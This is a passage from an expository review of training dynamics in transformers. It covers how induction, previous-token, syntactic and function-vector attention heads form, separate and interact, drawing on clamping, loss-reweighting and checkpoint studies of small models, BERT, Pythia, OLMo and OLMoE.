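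These groups also held together when Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, whereas random groups did not. So the small part of the variance left after removing the shared component is not just noise. But when they searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 groups, and they are unsure whether this is because sampling is harder in larger models or because those models respond to more patterns at once.

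The study concerns groups of tokens in trained models, so it doesn't show whether heads developed together. Finding out would be expensive. Baker and colleagues report that measuring every head of Pythia-1.4B at one checkpoint costs about $5,000. At that rate, covering 154 checkpoints, as Ji and colleagues did for Pythia-1B, would cost about $770,000.

### A map of tokens during training

In the small model, Wang and colleagues did follow susceptibilities through training. At each checkpoint, every token has a profile of 16 numbers, one for each head. They used the UMAP algorithm to place about 260,000 tokens on a map so that tokens with similar profiles are close together. They did this at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, near the ends of LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5.

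The map is long and thin because the first component dominates, and Wang and colleagues call it a "rainbow serpent" after the colours they gave to different kinds of token. Its development has several parts:

- At step 900, the different kinds of token are mostly mixed together.
- During LM2 and LM3, beginnings of words move toward one end and word endings toward the other. Many spaces break away from the main body, but most of the map is still mixed at step 9,000.
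- During LM4, repeated sequences separate from other tokens and the body becomes thicker. Among the repeated sequences, the second component's share of the variance rises from 2.3% to 6.4%.
- By step 17,500, the detached spaces have rejoined the body at one end, and by the end of training they have joined it at a second place, forming what Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin".

The thickening in LM4 fits the formation of the induction circuit, but it starts earlier, in LM2, when average susceptibilities for repeated sequences begin to grow slowly around step 2,000. They rise rapidly shortly before step 10,000.

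The spacing fin was a new discovery. It contains spaces that follow other spaces, with more preceding spaces toward its outer edge. This suggests that the model learns to count consecutive spaces, probably using many heads, though nobody has worked out how. The fin is a plausible case of change shared across much of the network, but it starts developing around step 1,000 and continues into LM5, so it doesn't correspond to any one stage.

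The maps from four training runs look much alike. The same kinds of token end up in similar places, and all four have a spacing fin, even though different heads take on the roles in each run. This suggests that the data and the architecture are common causes of the overall arrangement. The runs differ in how the fin forms. The spaces break away from the body in the first two runs but not in the other two.

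UMAP can mislead. It preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves large distances, tends to make sparse and crowded regions look equally dense, and can produce clusters that do not exist in the original data. Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours the algorithm uses from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and ignored anything that did not appear in every version.

The thickening is the better supported of the two main findings because it also shows up in the principal components. The fin, one of the map's most striking features, is not visible in a plot of the first three components. Those components cover 98.4% of the variance, so the fin depends on less than 2% of it. The average susceptibilities also change steadily with the number of preceding spaces, which suggests the fin is real, but the way it detaches and rejoins may be partly due to how UMAP draws gaps.

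### Why heads might start together and then separate

Sagitova and colleagues offer a theory of why heads would begin alike. In their model, each input is a sequence of *L* tokens, and each token is a list of *D* random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the task is to output that token. The signal is a mixture of fixed directions:

signal = θ₁*s*₁ + θ₂*s*₂ + … + θ_F *s*_F.

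The directions *s* are the same in every sequence, but the amounts θ can vary. In one version, θ₁ is constant and θ₂ is randomly positive or negative.

Each head *h* has a single vector *k*ₕ and gives token *X*ₗ the attention

*a*ₕₗ = exp(*k*ₕ · *X*ₗ) / Σⱼ exp(*k*ₕ · *X*ⱼ).

Each head outputs the attention-weighted average of the tokens, and the model averages the outputs of all the heads. The alignment between a head and a direction is *m* = *k*ₕ · *s*_f. When *D* is very large and the learning rate is very small, these alignments and the part of each head that lies outside the signal directions completely describe training.

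In the first phase, all the heads align with the average signal, which in the example is the constant direction *s*₁. They align quickly because moving toward the average lowers the loss from the start. A single head trained alone would move the same way, so in this model a common cause is enough to make the heads start together, without any coupling between them.

The second phase is slower. For a direction *f* whose amount averages zero, the loss near the start of specialization is approximately

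constant + *A*(Σₕ *m*ₕ)² − *Bv* Σₕ *m*ₕ²,

where *v* is the variance of θ_f, and *A* and *B* are positive. If all the heads move the same way, the first term raises the loss. If half of them move one way and half the other, their sum is zero and only the second term remains, which lowers the loss. The heads therefore separate, with some aligning with the positive version of the signal and others with the negative one. Here they really are coupled, since the best move for one head depends on what the others do.

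The formula also explains the delay and the order. When the heads split evenly, their alignments grow in proportion to *e*^(2*Bvτ*), where τ is training time multiplied by the learning rate. They start at about η/√*D*, where η is the initial size of the heads, so they become noticeable after a time of roughly

ln(√*D*/η)/(2*Bv*).

Directions with more variance come first, and the delay grows only logarithmically with *D*. In a simulation with *D* = 10,000, the heads began to align with the constant direction at about τ = 1 but did not separate until about τ = 10.

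The theory covers only a single layer with no residual stream, trained on new data in every batch. The proof for the second phase also requires a weak average signal and small initial weights. Simulations suggest that the separation occurs outside these limits too. Sagitova and colleagues rely partly on informal arguments and numerical solutions to describe what happens after the separation begins. The first phase disappears if the signal averages zero in every direction.

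The small language model's heads start out alike and separate later, and the falling share of the first component fits this account. But language has no obvious equivalent of the average signal. Common pairs of tokens are a reasonable candidate, since the model learns them first. Testing this would require changing how common those pairs are and checking whether the heads separate at a different time.

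### Heads that pick up directions one after another

In other simplified models, heads have no phase in which they all change together. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied attention without the exponential function in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. Their model is given input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule and must predict the output for a new input *x*.

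They compared two versions of the model. In both, β is the average of each example input multiplied by its output:

- Merged: prediction = Σₕ *v*ₕ β · (*U*ₕ*x*)
- Separate: prediction = Σₕ *v*ₕ (β · *k*ₕ)(*q*ₕ · *x*)

In the merged version, a single matrix *U*ₕ determines how a head compares the new input with the examples. The separate version uses two vectors instead, which is closer to how real transformers work. With enough heads, both versions can represent the same solutions.

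When training starts from small weights, the merged version's loss stays flat and then drops once, while the separate version's loss drops several times, with plateaus in between. At each of these drops, another head aligns with a new direction in which the inputs vary, starting with the direction of greatest variance. With four directions, the loss dropped four times. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast between one drop and several when they restored the exponential function.

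The same task can thus produce one transition or four, depending only on how the weights are arranged. Since the number of stages depends partly on the architecture, we cannot tell from that number alone how many separate things a network has learned.

The models also differ in what each head learns. In the separate version, each head that becomes active learns one direction. In the model of Sagitova and colleagues, ordinary softmax heads learn mixtures of directions, such as *s*₁ + *s*₂ and *s*₁ − *s*₂, so a newly learned direction changes several heads at once. The later stages of that model therefore involve more shared change than those of Zhang and colleagues' model, even though both models learn directions in order of variance.

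*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) describes another sequence, in a model that must solve several regression tasks at once. Each head gradually specializes in one task during a warm-up period in which the loss falls slowly. The heads have already specialized by the time the loss drops quickly, so a stage boundary based on the loss would come too late to capture this change.

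All three theories describe a single layer of attention. They can explain why heads in the same layer converge or separate, but not whether an induction head in one layer affects the development of a previous-token head in the layer before it.

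## Intervening to tell coupling from coincidence

Timing alone often cannot show whether two heads that change together are coupled, so researchers interfere with one change during training and watch the other. They can block the change, delay it, or supply its result from the first training step. If induction heads depend on previous-token heads, delaying the previous-token heads should delay the induction heads, and supplying the previous-token heads' output from the start should make the induction heads form sooner.

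*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an early experiment of this kind. Olsson and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture so that heads could get information about the preceding token without a previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally cannot form an induction circuit, then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. One would expect both results if induction heads normally cannot form until previous-token heads have.

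### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to single steps within the circuit. Their model receives two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the two characters again, and has to give that character's label. The labels change at random between examples, so the model cannot memorize them and has to find the right one earlier in the sequence. With 50 characters and five labels, there are 78,400 different training examples.

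The model has two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, like the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues. Its learning rate is constant, so no schedule can make its parts change at the same time. The model first learns to choose between the two labels in the example, with an accuracy of 50% and a loss that stays near ln 2 (0.69). Then the loss drops suddenly as induction heads form, and accuracy reaches 99.99%.

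Singh and colleagues divide the work of the circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous position.
2. That head copies what it finds there into the residual stream.
3. A second-layer head reads the parts of the residual stream that it needs for matching and for copying.
4. The second-layer head matches the final image with its earlier appearance.
5. The second-layer head copies the label to the output.

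To find out which steps interact, they used clamping, which holds part of the computation at a chosen value throughout training while the rest learns as usual. They clamped the heads' activity rather than their weights, because networks that start from different weights use different parts of the residual stream for the same information. When they froze a new network's first layer at weights from a trained network, the new network learned much faster if both had started from the same initial weights.

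For the main experiments, they kept only one second-layer head, the strongest.

| What the clamp supplies | What the model still has to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop; the change lasts about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous position | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| The first layer's output | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop; about 75,000 iterations |
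| Correct attention in the induction head | Copying | Smooth, with no plateau |
| Copying | The first layer's work and matching | Short plateau, then a drop; about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's output and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |

The paper calls the units iterations, but they may be single examples, with 32 examples in each weight update. The comparison between the rows is the same either way.

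A plateau followed by a drop suggests that at least two of the parts still being learned depend on each other. The curve keeps this shape when the clamp supplies the first layer's output, so matching and copying must interact. It also keeps this shape when the clamp supplies copying, so matching must also interact with the first layer. The curve is smooth when only copying is left to learn, and nearly smooth when only matching is, so neither seems to contain smaller parts that depend on each other.

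Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: a previous-token subcircuit (steps 1 and 2), a matching subcircuit (step 4 and the reading it needs), and a copying subcircuit (step 5 and the reading it needs). Earlier researchers had suspected the first two but mostly assumed that copying was easy. None of the clamps leaves the previous-token subcircuit to learn by itself, so the evidence that it is a single part is weaker than it is for the other two.

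### Why smooth parts can produce a sudden drop

A toy model in the same paper shows how this could work. The model learns three vectors, **a**, **b** and **c**, whose product has to match a target:

loss = ½ Σ (*a*ᵢ\**b*ⱼ\**c*ₖ\* − *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ*c*ₖ)²,

where the asterisks mark the true values and the sum covers every combination of *i*, *j* and *k*. The main point is easier to see if each vector is a single number and the target is 1. The loss is then ½(1 − *abc*)², and training changes *a* at the rate

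d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*),

with matching equations for *b* and *c*. The error is largest at the start, but *a* barely moves because its rate of change is also proportional to *bc*, which is tiny when *b* and *c* are small.

If all three numbers start at 0.01, each grows at a rate of about *a*², which gives *a* ≈ 0.01/(1 − 0.01*t*). It takes 50 units of time for *a* to double to 0.02, 25 more to reach 0.04, and 12.5 more to reach 0.08. The product is still only about 0.0005 at that point, and nearly all of the improvement comes in the last few units before *t* = 100. Clamping one or two of the numbers at 1 removes most of the wait:

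| Numbers still learning | Time until the product reaches 10% of the target | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 98 | 2.0 |
| Two | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| One | 0.1 | 2.2 |

With one number left, the equation is d*a*/d*t* = 1 − *a*, which gives ordinary exponential learning with no plateau. The clamps here shorten the wait before the drop but not the drop. In the transformer, supplying the first layer's output also made the drop sharper, so the toy model explains the plateau better than it explains how long the drop takes.

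The plateau arises because the point where all three numbers are zero is a saddle, a flat place from which the loss can go up or down. Raising each number to a small ε lowers the loss by about ε³, and setting one of them to −ε instead raises it by about the same amount. If training adjusts only two numbers, the change is about ε². That is 100 times as large when ε is 0.01, so training leaves the saddle much sooner.

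The three numbers are coupled, because *a* and *b* never change if *c* stays at zero. A stage can therefore be one reorganization even though each part would learn smoothly if the others were already in place.

Measurements at successive checkpoints would not reveal this. If someone combines *a* from each checkpoint of an ordinary run with the correct *b* and *c*, the result still shows a plateau and a jump, because *a* could not grow until *b* and *c* did. Singh and colleagues found the same for copying in the transformer. When they corrected the induction head's attention only at the checkpoints of an ordinary run, copying seemed to appear suddenly. When they supplied the correct attention from the start of training, copying improved smoothly.

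### Second-layer heads that can learn alone

The second-layer heads are much less dependent on each other. When Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of them throughout training, the remaining head learned the task almost perfectly, whichever one it was, but took longer than the full network.

After ordinary training, the heads' contributions add up. Removing head 3, the strongest, lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, to about 98%, and removing any other head lowers it by almost nothing. Keeping only head 3 also gives an accuracy of about 98%. Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that none of them matters much.

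Redundancy also makes it harder to see the role of the three previous-token heads in the first layer. Removing them one at a time has a strong effect for only one of them. Yet any one of the three is enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance, even when every other first-layer head is removed.

The second-layer heads do seem to affect each other's timing. Head 3 learns fastest by itself and also forms first in the full network. Head 1 is the third slowest by itself but forms second in the full network, so the presence of the other heads probably speeds it up. One possible reason is that later heads correct errors left by earlier ones. The evidence for this is mixed:

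- On the 1,553 training examples that head 3 gets wrong by itself, the other heads mostly do worse than usual, which counts against the idea.
- Head 3 is relatively bad at copying two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5, which form later, almost never miscopy those two. This supports it.

The same question came up for the small language model, where induction head 1:6 forms thousands of steps after 1:7. If its heads behave like these, 1:6 could form without 1:7, but it might form at a different time.

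### One visible delay with different local causes

Singh and colleagues also changed the data. Using either more characters or more labels delayed the drop in loss. The two delays look alike in the full network's loss curve, but the clamps show that they have different causes.

| Change to the data | Whole circuit | Matching alone | Copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More characters | Later | Slower | Unchanged |
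| More labels | Later | Unchanged | Slower |

This makes sense because telling more characters apart requires more precise matching, and more labels require more precise copying. When the clamp supplied only the first layer's output, leaving matching and copying to develop together, both changes to the data delayed learning and the difference disappeared. The pattern held for most starting weights, though a model with 15 labels sometimes learned as quickly as one with 10.

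When components are coupled, a difficulty in one can look like a property of the whole network. If matching develops slowly, for example, copying is delayed too. A stage that comes late in two training runs may therefore have been delayed by a different component in each.

### What a clamp can distort

A clamp supplies an input that no real network would produce. In place of the first layer's output, Singh and colleagues gave the second layer the previous-token information and the original tokens separately. An ordinary network adds these together in the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn to separate them. They acknowledge that their version is easier, so some of the reduction from 200,000 iterations to 75,000 may come from the easier input rather than from previous-token heads. The copying clamp also practically rules out the three labels that are not in the example, which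 the model would otherwise have to learn to do.

They did test imperfect attention in the induction head. Learning slowed as the clamped attention became less accurate, and the plateau returned when the head attended equally to the right and wrong labels. The copying step can therefore be learned smoothly with imperfect attention, provided it favours the right label clearly enough.

The three subcircuits also do not correspond neatly to separate heads. The five first-layer heads that are not previous-token heads help with copying. With the second layer's attention held fixed, removing these five heads lowers accuracy to 34%, while removing the three previous-token heads leaves it at 99.85%. Clamping the whole first layer therefore also replaces part of the copying subcircuit.

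*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives some independent support from another simplified model, in which 19 numbers are enough to describe the attention. Three of these numbers together form an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head emerged as usual or slightly faster, so it did not depend on the other sixteen. Both results come from small models trained on a single task. In a language model, a previous-token head can have several uses, and blocking it may disturb all of them.

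### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened in BERT, a larger model trained on ordinary text. BERT is a 12-layer masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to attend to grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure and find that it appears abruptly during a steep fall in the loss.

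Later in the same fall in the loss, the model abruptly improves at grammar. BLiMP tests this with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", where the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. The fall therefore includes at least two changes, one in attention and one in behaviour.

Comparing finished models would suggest that the two are unrelated. Among 25 BERT models trained from different starting weights, those with more syntactic attention had neither a lower loss nor better grammar. To test the connection during training, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

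loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically connected words).

For each pair of words, the added term uses the highest attention from any head. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ promotes it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
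|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training removed the abrupt improvement in grammar. Other interventions changed when syntactic attention appeared, and grammar still improved after it did. This is good evidence for at least a chain, in which syntactic attention leads to the improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues did not test whether holding back grammar affects syntactic attention, so the dependence could be mutual.

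"Sudden Drops in the Loss" calls syntactic attention necessary for grammatical ability, which is a little too strong. Models trained with that attention suppressed still scored about 0.67 on BLiMP, compared with the usual 0.74. Guessing would score 0.50, so they kept about 0.17 of the usual 0.24 gain and evidently learned much of the grammar in some other way.

Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammar beyond the usual level, and it made the loss and the GLUE score much worse. In the promoted models, grammar began to improve before syntactic attention had finished developing, so a certain amount of it may be enough. If all 25 finished models had passed that point, this would explain why having more of it made no difference among them.

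Suppressing syntactic attention only briefly let another strategy, which seems to rely on more distant words, develop sooner. If the suppression ended by step 3,000, syntactic attention then appeared earlier and more strongly than usual, and the loss was slightly lower. This advantage was no longer significant after more training. If the suppression lasted much longer, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never came. The worst time to end the suppression was around step 6,000, during the other strategy's transition.

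Changes within a stage can therefore also compete. In the mutualism model, *M* would then be negative, meaning that growth in one ability slows growth in another.

Suppression also seemed to split one large change into several. In the ordinary model, predictions from short and long stretches of text improved together. With syntactic attention suppressed, predictions from the longest stretches improved first and those from shorter ones followed in turn, although the overall loss fell smoothly. But checkpoints were further apart by the time the ordinary model changed, so its improvements may only look simultaneous.

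The penalty may also have affected more than syntax. Grammatically connected words are often close together, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Some of the damage could therefore come from discouraging attention to nearby words in general. A useful control would penalize attention to unconnected words at the same distances. Chen and colleagues accept that a closely related factor might be responsible, though they expect it to be tied to syntax.

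### Interventions on induction in language models

More recent experiments have changed how much certain tokens count in training. In the study that strengthened and weakened the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet gave tokens that continue repeated sequences a weight of zero, one, two or four, and trained four small language models at each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. The previous-token heads' scores showed a similar pattern.

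If previous-token heads formed only for other reasons, such as predicting common sequences, removing the repeated sequences should have left them largely intact. The result suggests that they depend partly on the induction heads, which would make the circuit coupled and not just a chain. But the removed tokens may also train the previous-token heads directly. The intervention also affected other parts of the model, including its responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Switching off the induction heads without changing the data would be a better test.

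The timing of emphasis on repeated sequences also matters. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* describes several training runs of a 3-million-parameter model, all with the same starting parameters and data order. In each run, repeated sequences had four times their usual weight during a different 500-step period.

| Period with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Starting at step 0 or 1,000 | Late, or no stable heads |
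| Starting at step 2,000 | Little change in timing |
| Starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 | Early, from about step 5,000 instead of 7,000 |

The late periods may help because previous-token heads have begun to develop by then, so an induction head can use their output. This would fit the toy model, where each part learns faster once the others have grown. However, the toy model doesn't explain why early emphasis hurts, and the experiment did not measure previous-token heads.

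Training data can make induction heads develop faster in larger models too. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) cites a study that traced the heads to particular training examples and used that finding to speed up their development in Pythia models of several sizes.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether induction heads make a wide range of other in-context learning abilities possible. Many researchers had assumed so because the heads and these abilities seem to appear in the same short period of training. Some of these abilities require more than copying. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", for example, the model has to supply "Cairo", which is not in the text.

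Researchers trained models with 1 billion weights on the Pile. In one model, they excluded from the loss any token that an induction head could predict from an earlier repetition, which was 31.7% of the tokens. By step 5,000, an ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the modified model only 13.3%. A control model that excluded the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the drop in copying came from which tokens were excluded. Of 128 heads, 12 had strong induction-like attention in the ordinary model and one did in the modified model.

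Abilities that go beyond copying appeared at about the same time in the modified model as in the ordinary one. On 34 tasks that test these abilities, the modified model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. In some tasks, a model can copy the right answer from the examples. With those cases excluded, the modified model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Trends were similar in models with 2.8 billion weights.

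So in ordinary training, these abilities and the induction heads develop in the same stage but are only weakly coupled. In BERT, by contrast, suppressing the earlier change prevented some of the later improvement.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked in-context learning in stage LM4 of the small language model by how much the loss dropped from early to late in a text. In the modified models of Şahin and colleagues, this measure got worse during training even as the abilities beyond copying developed, so its improvement in LM4 is mainly evidence of copying.

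Şahin and colleagues weakened induction but did not eliminate it, so a small amount could still be necessary. Some of what remained may have come from the previous-token heads, which probably also form for other reasons, such as joining the pieces of a word. To test this, they fed an untrained model the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, where that layer had a strong previous-token head. The highest induction-like attention score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three heads with the highest scores in the modified model were among those whose scores rose. A previous-token head can evidently give later heads a slight tendency toward induction before training has changed them.

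## Judging stages in larger language models

Estimating a learning coefficient for every head of a large model takes a lot of compute, and so does retraining the model with one head held back. Most research on larger models therefore relies on existing checkpoints and on scores that are easier to compute, such as how much a head attends to one particular position. Some of these models were trained on 60 to 1,000 times as much text as the small language model, so their checkpoints also show what happens to heads long after they form.

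### The original phase change

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. In the models with more than one layer, four things happened in the same early window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens:

- Induction heads formed.
- In-context learning, measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there.
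- The loss curve had a small bump, the only place where its fall sped up.
- The model's predictions on 10,000 sample tokens, which had been changing in one direction, turned in another.

Olsson and colleagues called this a "phase change" and compared it to ice melting. The bump in the loss suggested a widespread change, because the loss averages so many predictions that most new abilities don't visibly affect it. The same coincidence appeared in dozens of models, so it was unlikely to be chance, and induction heads and in-context learning shifted together when they changed the architecture.

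This is good evidence that the changes are connected, but induction heads are not necessarily what connects them. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine layers through the residual stream, which would let induction heads and several other mechanisms form at once. The learning rate could also have some influence, since in the small models it rose until 1.5 billion tokens and the phase change came between 1 and 3 billion.

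The timing is also less precise in the large models than in the small ones. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 steps but the large ones only at doubling intervals, 14 or 15 times in all. For most of the large models, three successive checkpoints came at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the window. A change at 2.2 billion tokens and another at 4.2 billion would have looked simultaneous.

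In-context learning has since turned out to be more than one ability. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads hurt the model's ability to learn a task from examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads hurt it much more. In Pythia models, induction heads appear at around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, so an important part of in-context learning develops well after the phase change.

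### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. For each of four simple tasks, they searched every checkpoint for the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

In the model with 160 million weights, individual heads gained and lost functions while performance stayed about the same. After 4 billion tokens of training, head 4:6 became a name-mover head, which completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John by copying the name mentioned only once. It suddenly stopped doing this at 30 billion tokens. Head 5:9 was the main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". It lost this function near the end of training,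 just as head 11:0 gained it.

To find out whether the model still solved the name task in the same way, Tigges and colleagues worked out its algorithm at the end of training:

1. Induction heads, helped in most of the models by heads that detect duplicate tokens, find the name that appears twice.
2. Another group of heads uses this information to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name, and copy-suppression heads make the repeated one less likely.

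At each checkpoint, they identified the heads doing each job and measured how much of the effect at each step passed through them. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It did not shift dramatically when heads changed jobs.

The function is therefore unified in a way that its parts are not. This resembles the reading of Piaget in which a structured whole is a way of organizing abilities, regardless of when each one develops. One objection to that reading was that an observer can find an organization that the child does not use. Here the ablations show that the model uses each step, so the organization is more than a convenient description.

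But the stability of an algorithm does not show that it formed in one reorganization. Tigges and colleagues measured it only from the point when all the types of head were present. A share of just over 50% also means that the model may reach the answer in other ways. They tested the full algorithm on only one task, and more complicated tasks may be solvable in more ways.

The result suggests that jobs, rather than particular heads, may be coupled. Name-mover heads depend on the output of step 2, whichever heads perform it. Blocking a single head might therefore have little effect because another takes over, even if blocking the whole job would stop the stage. The exchange between heads 5:9 and 11:0 also looks coupled, since their changes coincided so late in training, but nobody has held one back to test the effect on the other.

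### Three models with about a billion active weights

Xu looked for several kinds of attention head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights, and it uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Xu mainly measured the ratio of the attention a head gives to a target position to what it would give if it spread its attention evenly. Xu counted a head as an induction head if this ratio was at least 50.

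| Milestone, in billions of tokens | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public checkpoint | 0.002 | 2 | 20 |
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 30 previous-token heads | 6 | 117 | 20 |
| At least 10% of heads are attention sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50% of heads are attention sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |

In OLMo, induction heads and attention sinks clearly form in separate periods. No head is a sink at 52 billion tokens, more than twice as far into training as the induction milestone. In OLMoE, the periods overlap somewhat. A few heads are sinks by 20 billion tokens, but it takes about 20 times as long for half the heads to become sinks.

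In Pythia, the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the first 10% of sinks all seem to arrive at 6 billion tokens, but Xu's previous checkpoint for these measurements was at 1 billion, so they could have arrived at different times in between. Xu also found that the highest induction ratio in the model was already 125 at 2.1 billion tokens, so at least one induction head had formed by then. Xu did not count the sinks at that checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the induction head or the sinks came first.

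The dates for OLMoE are even less informative. Induction and previous-token heads are both already present at the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so they could have formed together or billions of tokens apart.

In OLMo, induction heads reach their milestone long before the previous-token heads they depend on. The order seems backwards probably because the induction milestone requires three heads, while the previous-token milestone requires thirty. A few previous-token heads are enough for an induction circuit, and the rest can form later.

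Xu also describes the growth of sinks as a sharp transition in OLMo and a gradual rise in the other two models. In OLMo, sinks rose from 7% of heads to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, or about 0.4 percentage points per billion tokens. In Pythia, they rose from 11% to 30% between 6 and 21 billion tokens, about three times as fast. OLMo's transition looks sharper mainly because Xu compares the models on a logarithmic time scale. It could still be sharper per token if most of the jump happened in a small part of the gap between checkpoints.

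None of these types of head is present at the start of Pythia's training. In all three models, the first two layers contain no sinks at any checkpoint. This means little early in training, when no layer has any, but it remains true after sinks make up more than half of all heads. Xu attributes it to the architecture, since heads in the first layers have little information from other positions.

Even the layers that develop sinks do so at different times. Sinks appear first in the middle of the network and spread outward. In OLMoE, several middle layers have sinks by 20 billion tokens, but layer 2 has none until about 2.5 trillion.

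### What becomes of early induction heads

Xu tested every head at each checkpoint, and so could compare the first induction heads with the final ones. The overlap between the two groups (the number of heads in both, divided by the number in either) was only 0.29 to 0.33. Each group has no more than about six heads, so a single head makes a large difference. In OLMo, the overlap is low only because heads joined later, and none left. But the other two models lost some of their strongest induction heads. The ratio for head 7:15 of OLMoE, for example, fell from 165 to 3.

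Ablation showed that heads could leave the induction group in two different ways. In Pythia, three early induction heads became attention sinks. Removing them when they first formed lowered accuracy at continuing repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training had no harmful effect. In OLMoE, head 6:1 began to attend to earlier copies of the current token instead of to the token after them. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop because the models' accuracy on this test was then about 4% to 5%.

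Head 6:1 had therefore changed its function within the circuit. A researcher who relied on its attention score would have concluded that it was no longer part of the circuit. A researcher using the same score would also miss head 3:15, which attended to duplicate tokens throughout training and never qualified as an induction head, even though removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points.

Yin and Steinhardt found a third outcome in Pythia models, where many of the strongest function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training that fell as their function-vector scores rose. They suggest that learning induction may help heads develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may combine induction with something else, which would make their attention more varied and lower their induction scores.

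They chose the top 2% of heads for each function at the end of training (two or three of the 128 heads in Pythia-1B) and traced them back. This method can show where the final function-vector heads came from, but not what usually happens to early induction heads, because any that turned into sinks would be missing from both groups.

Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction, from function-vector to induction. This is partly because, when most induction heads formed, there were hardly any function-vector heads that could have turned into them.

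The stepping-stone idea also predicts that preventing induction heads from forming will delay or weaken the later mechanism. Şahin and colleagues came close to testing this when they greatly reduced induction during training. Abilities beyond copying still developed at about the usual time, so they probably don't need strong induction heads first.

### Factual knowledge in a larger model

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, learns to complete factual sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of". They tested about 40 checkpoints on 160 facts about places and people. For each token, they traced the prediction back through the network to find which of its 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs contributed.

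They then sorted the heads by how widely each contributed. General heads helped with tokens throughout the sentences, while entity heads helped mainly with subjects and answers. Relation heads helped with the answers to one kind of question, such as questions about capital cities, and fact heads helped with the answers to questions about particular facts. The remaining heads counted as inactive.

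| Role | Heads at first checkpoint | Heads at the end | Chance of keeping the role until the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Relation | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Fact | 11 | 99 | 48% |

General heads settle before more specialized ones. If the chances in the last column stayed constant, a general head would keep its role for about 20 checkpoints on average, and a fact head for only two. Fact heads often became inactive or began to help with a whole kind of question.

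Some of this difference probably comes from how Hakimi and colleagues assign the roles. A head counts as general if it contributes to more than 10% of tokens, averaged over all 160 sentences, but the score for a fact head depends on the few tokens in a single answer. The fact-head score is bound to be noisier, so heads near its cut-off will move in and out of the role more often, even if their weights barely change. Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable cut-offs gave the same overall trends, but changing the cut-off would not remove the difference in noise.

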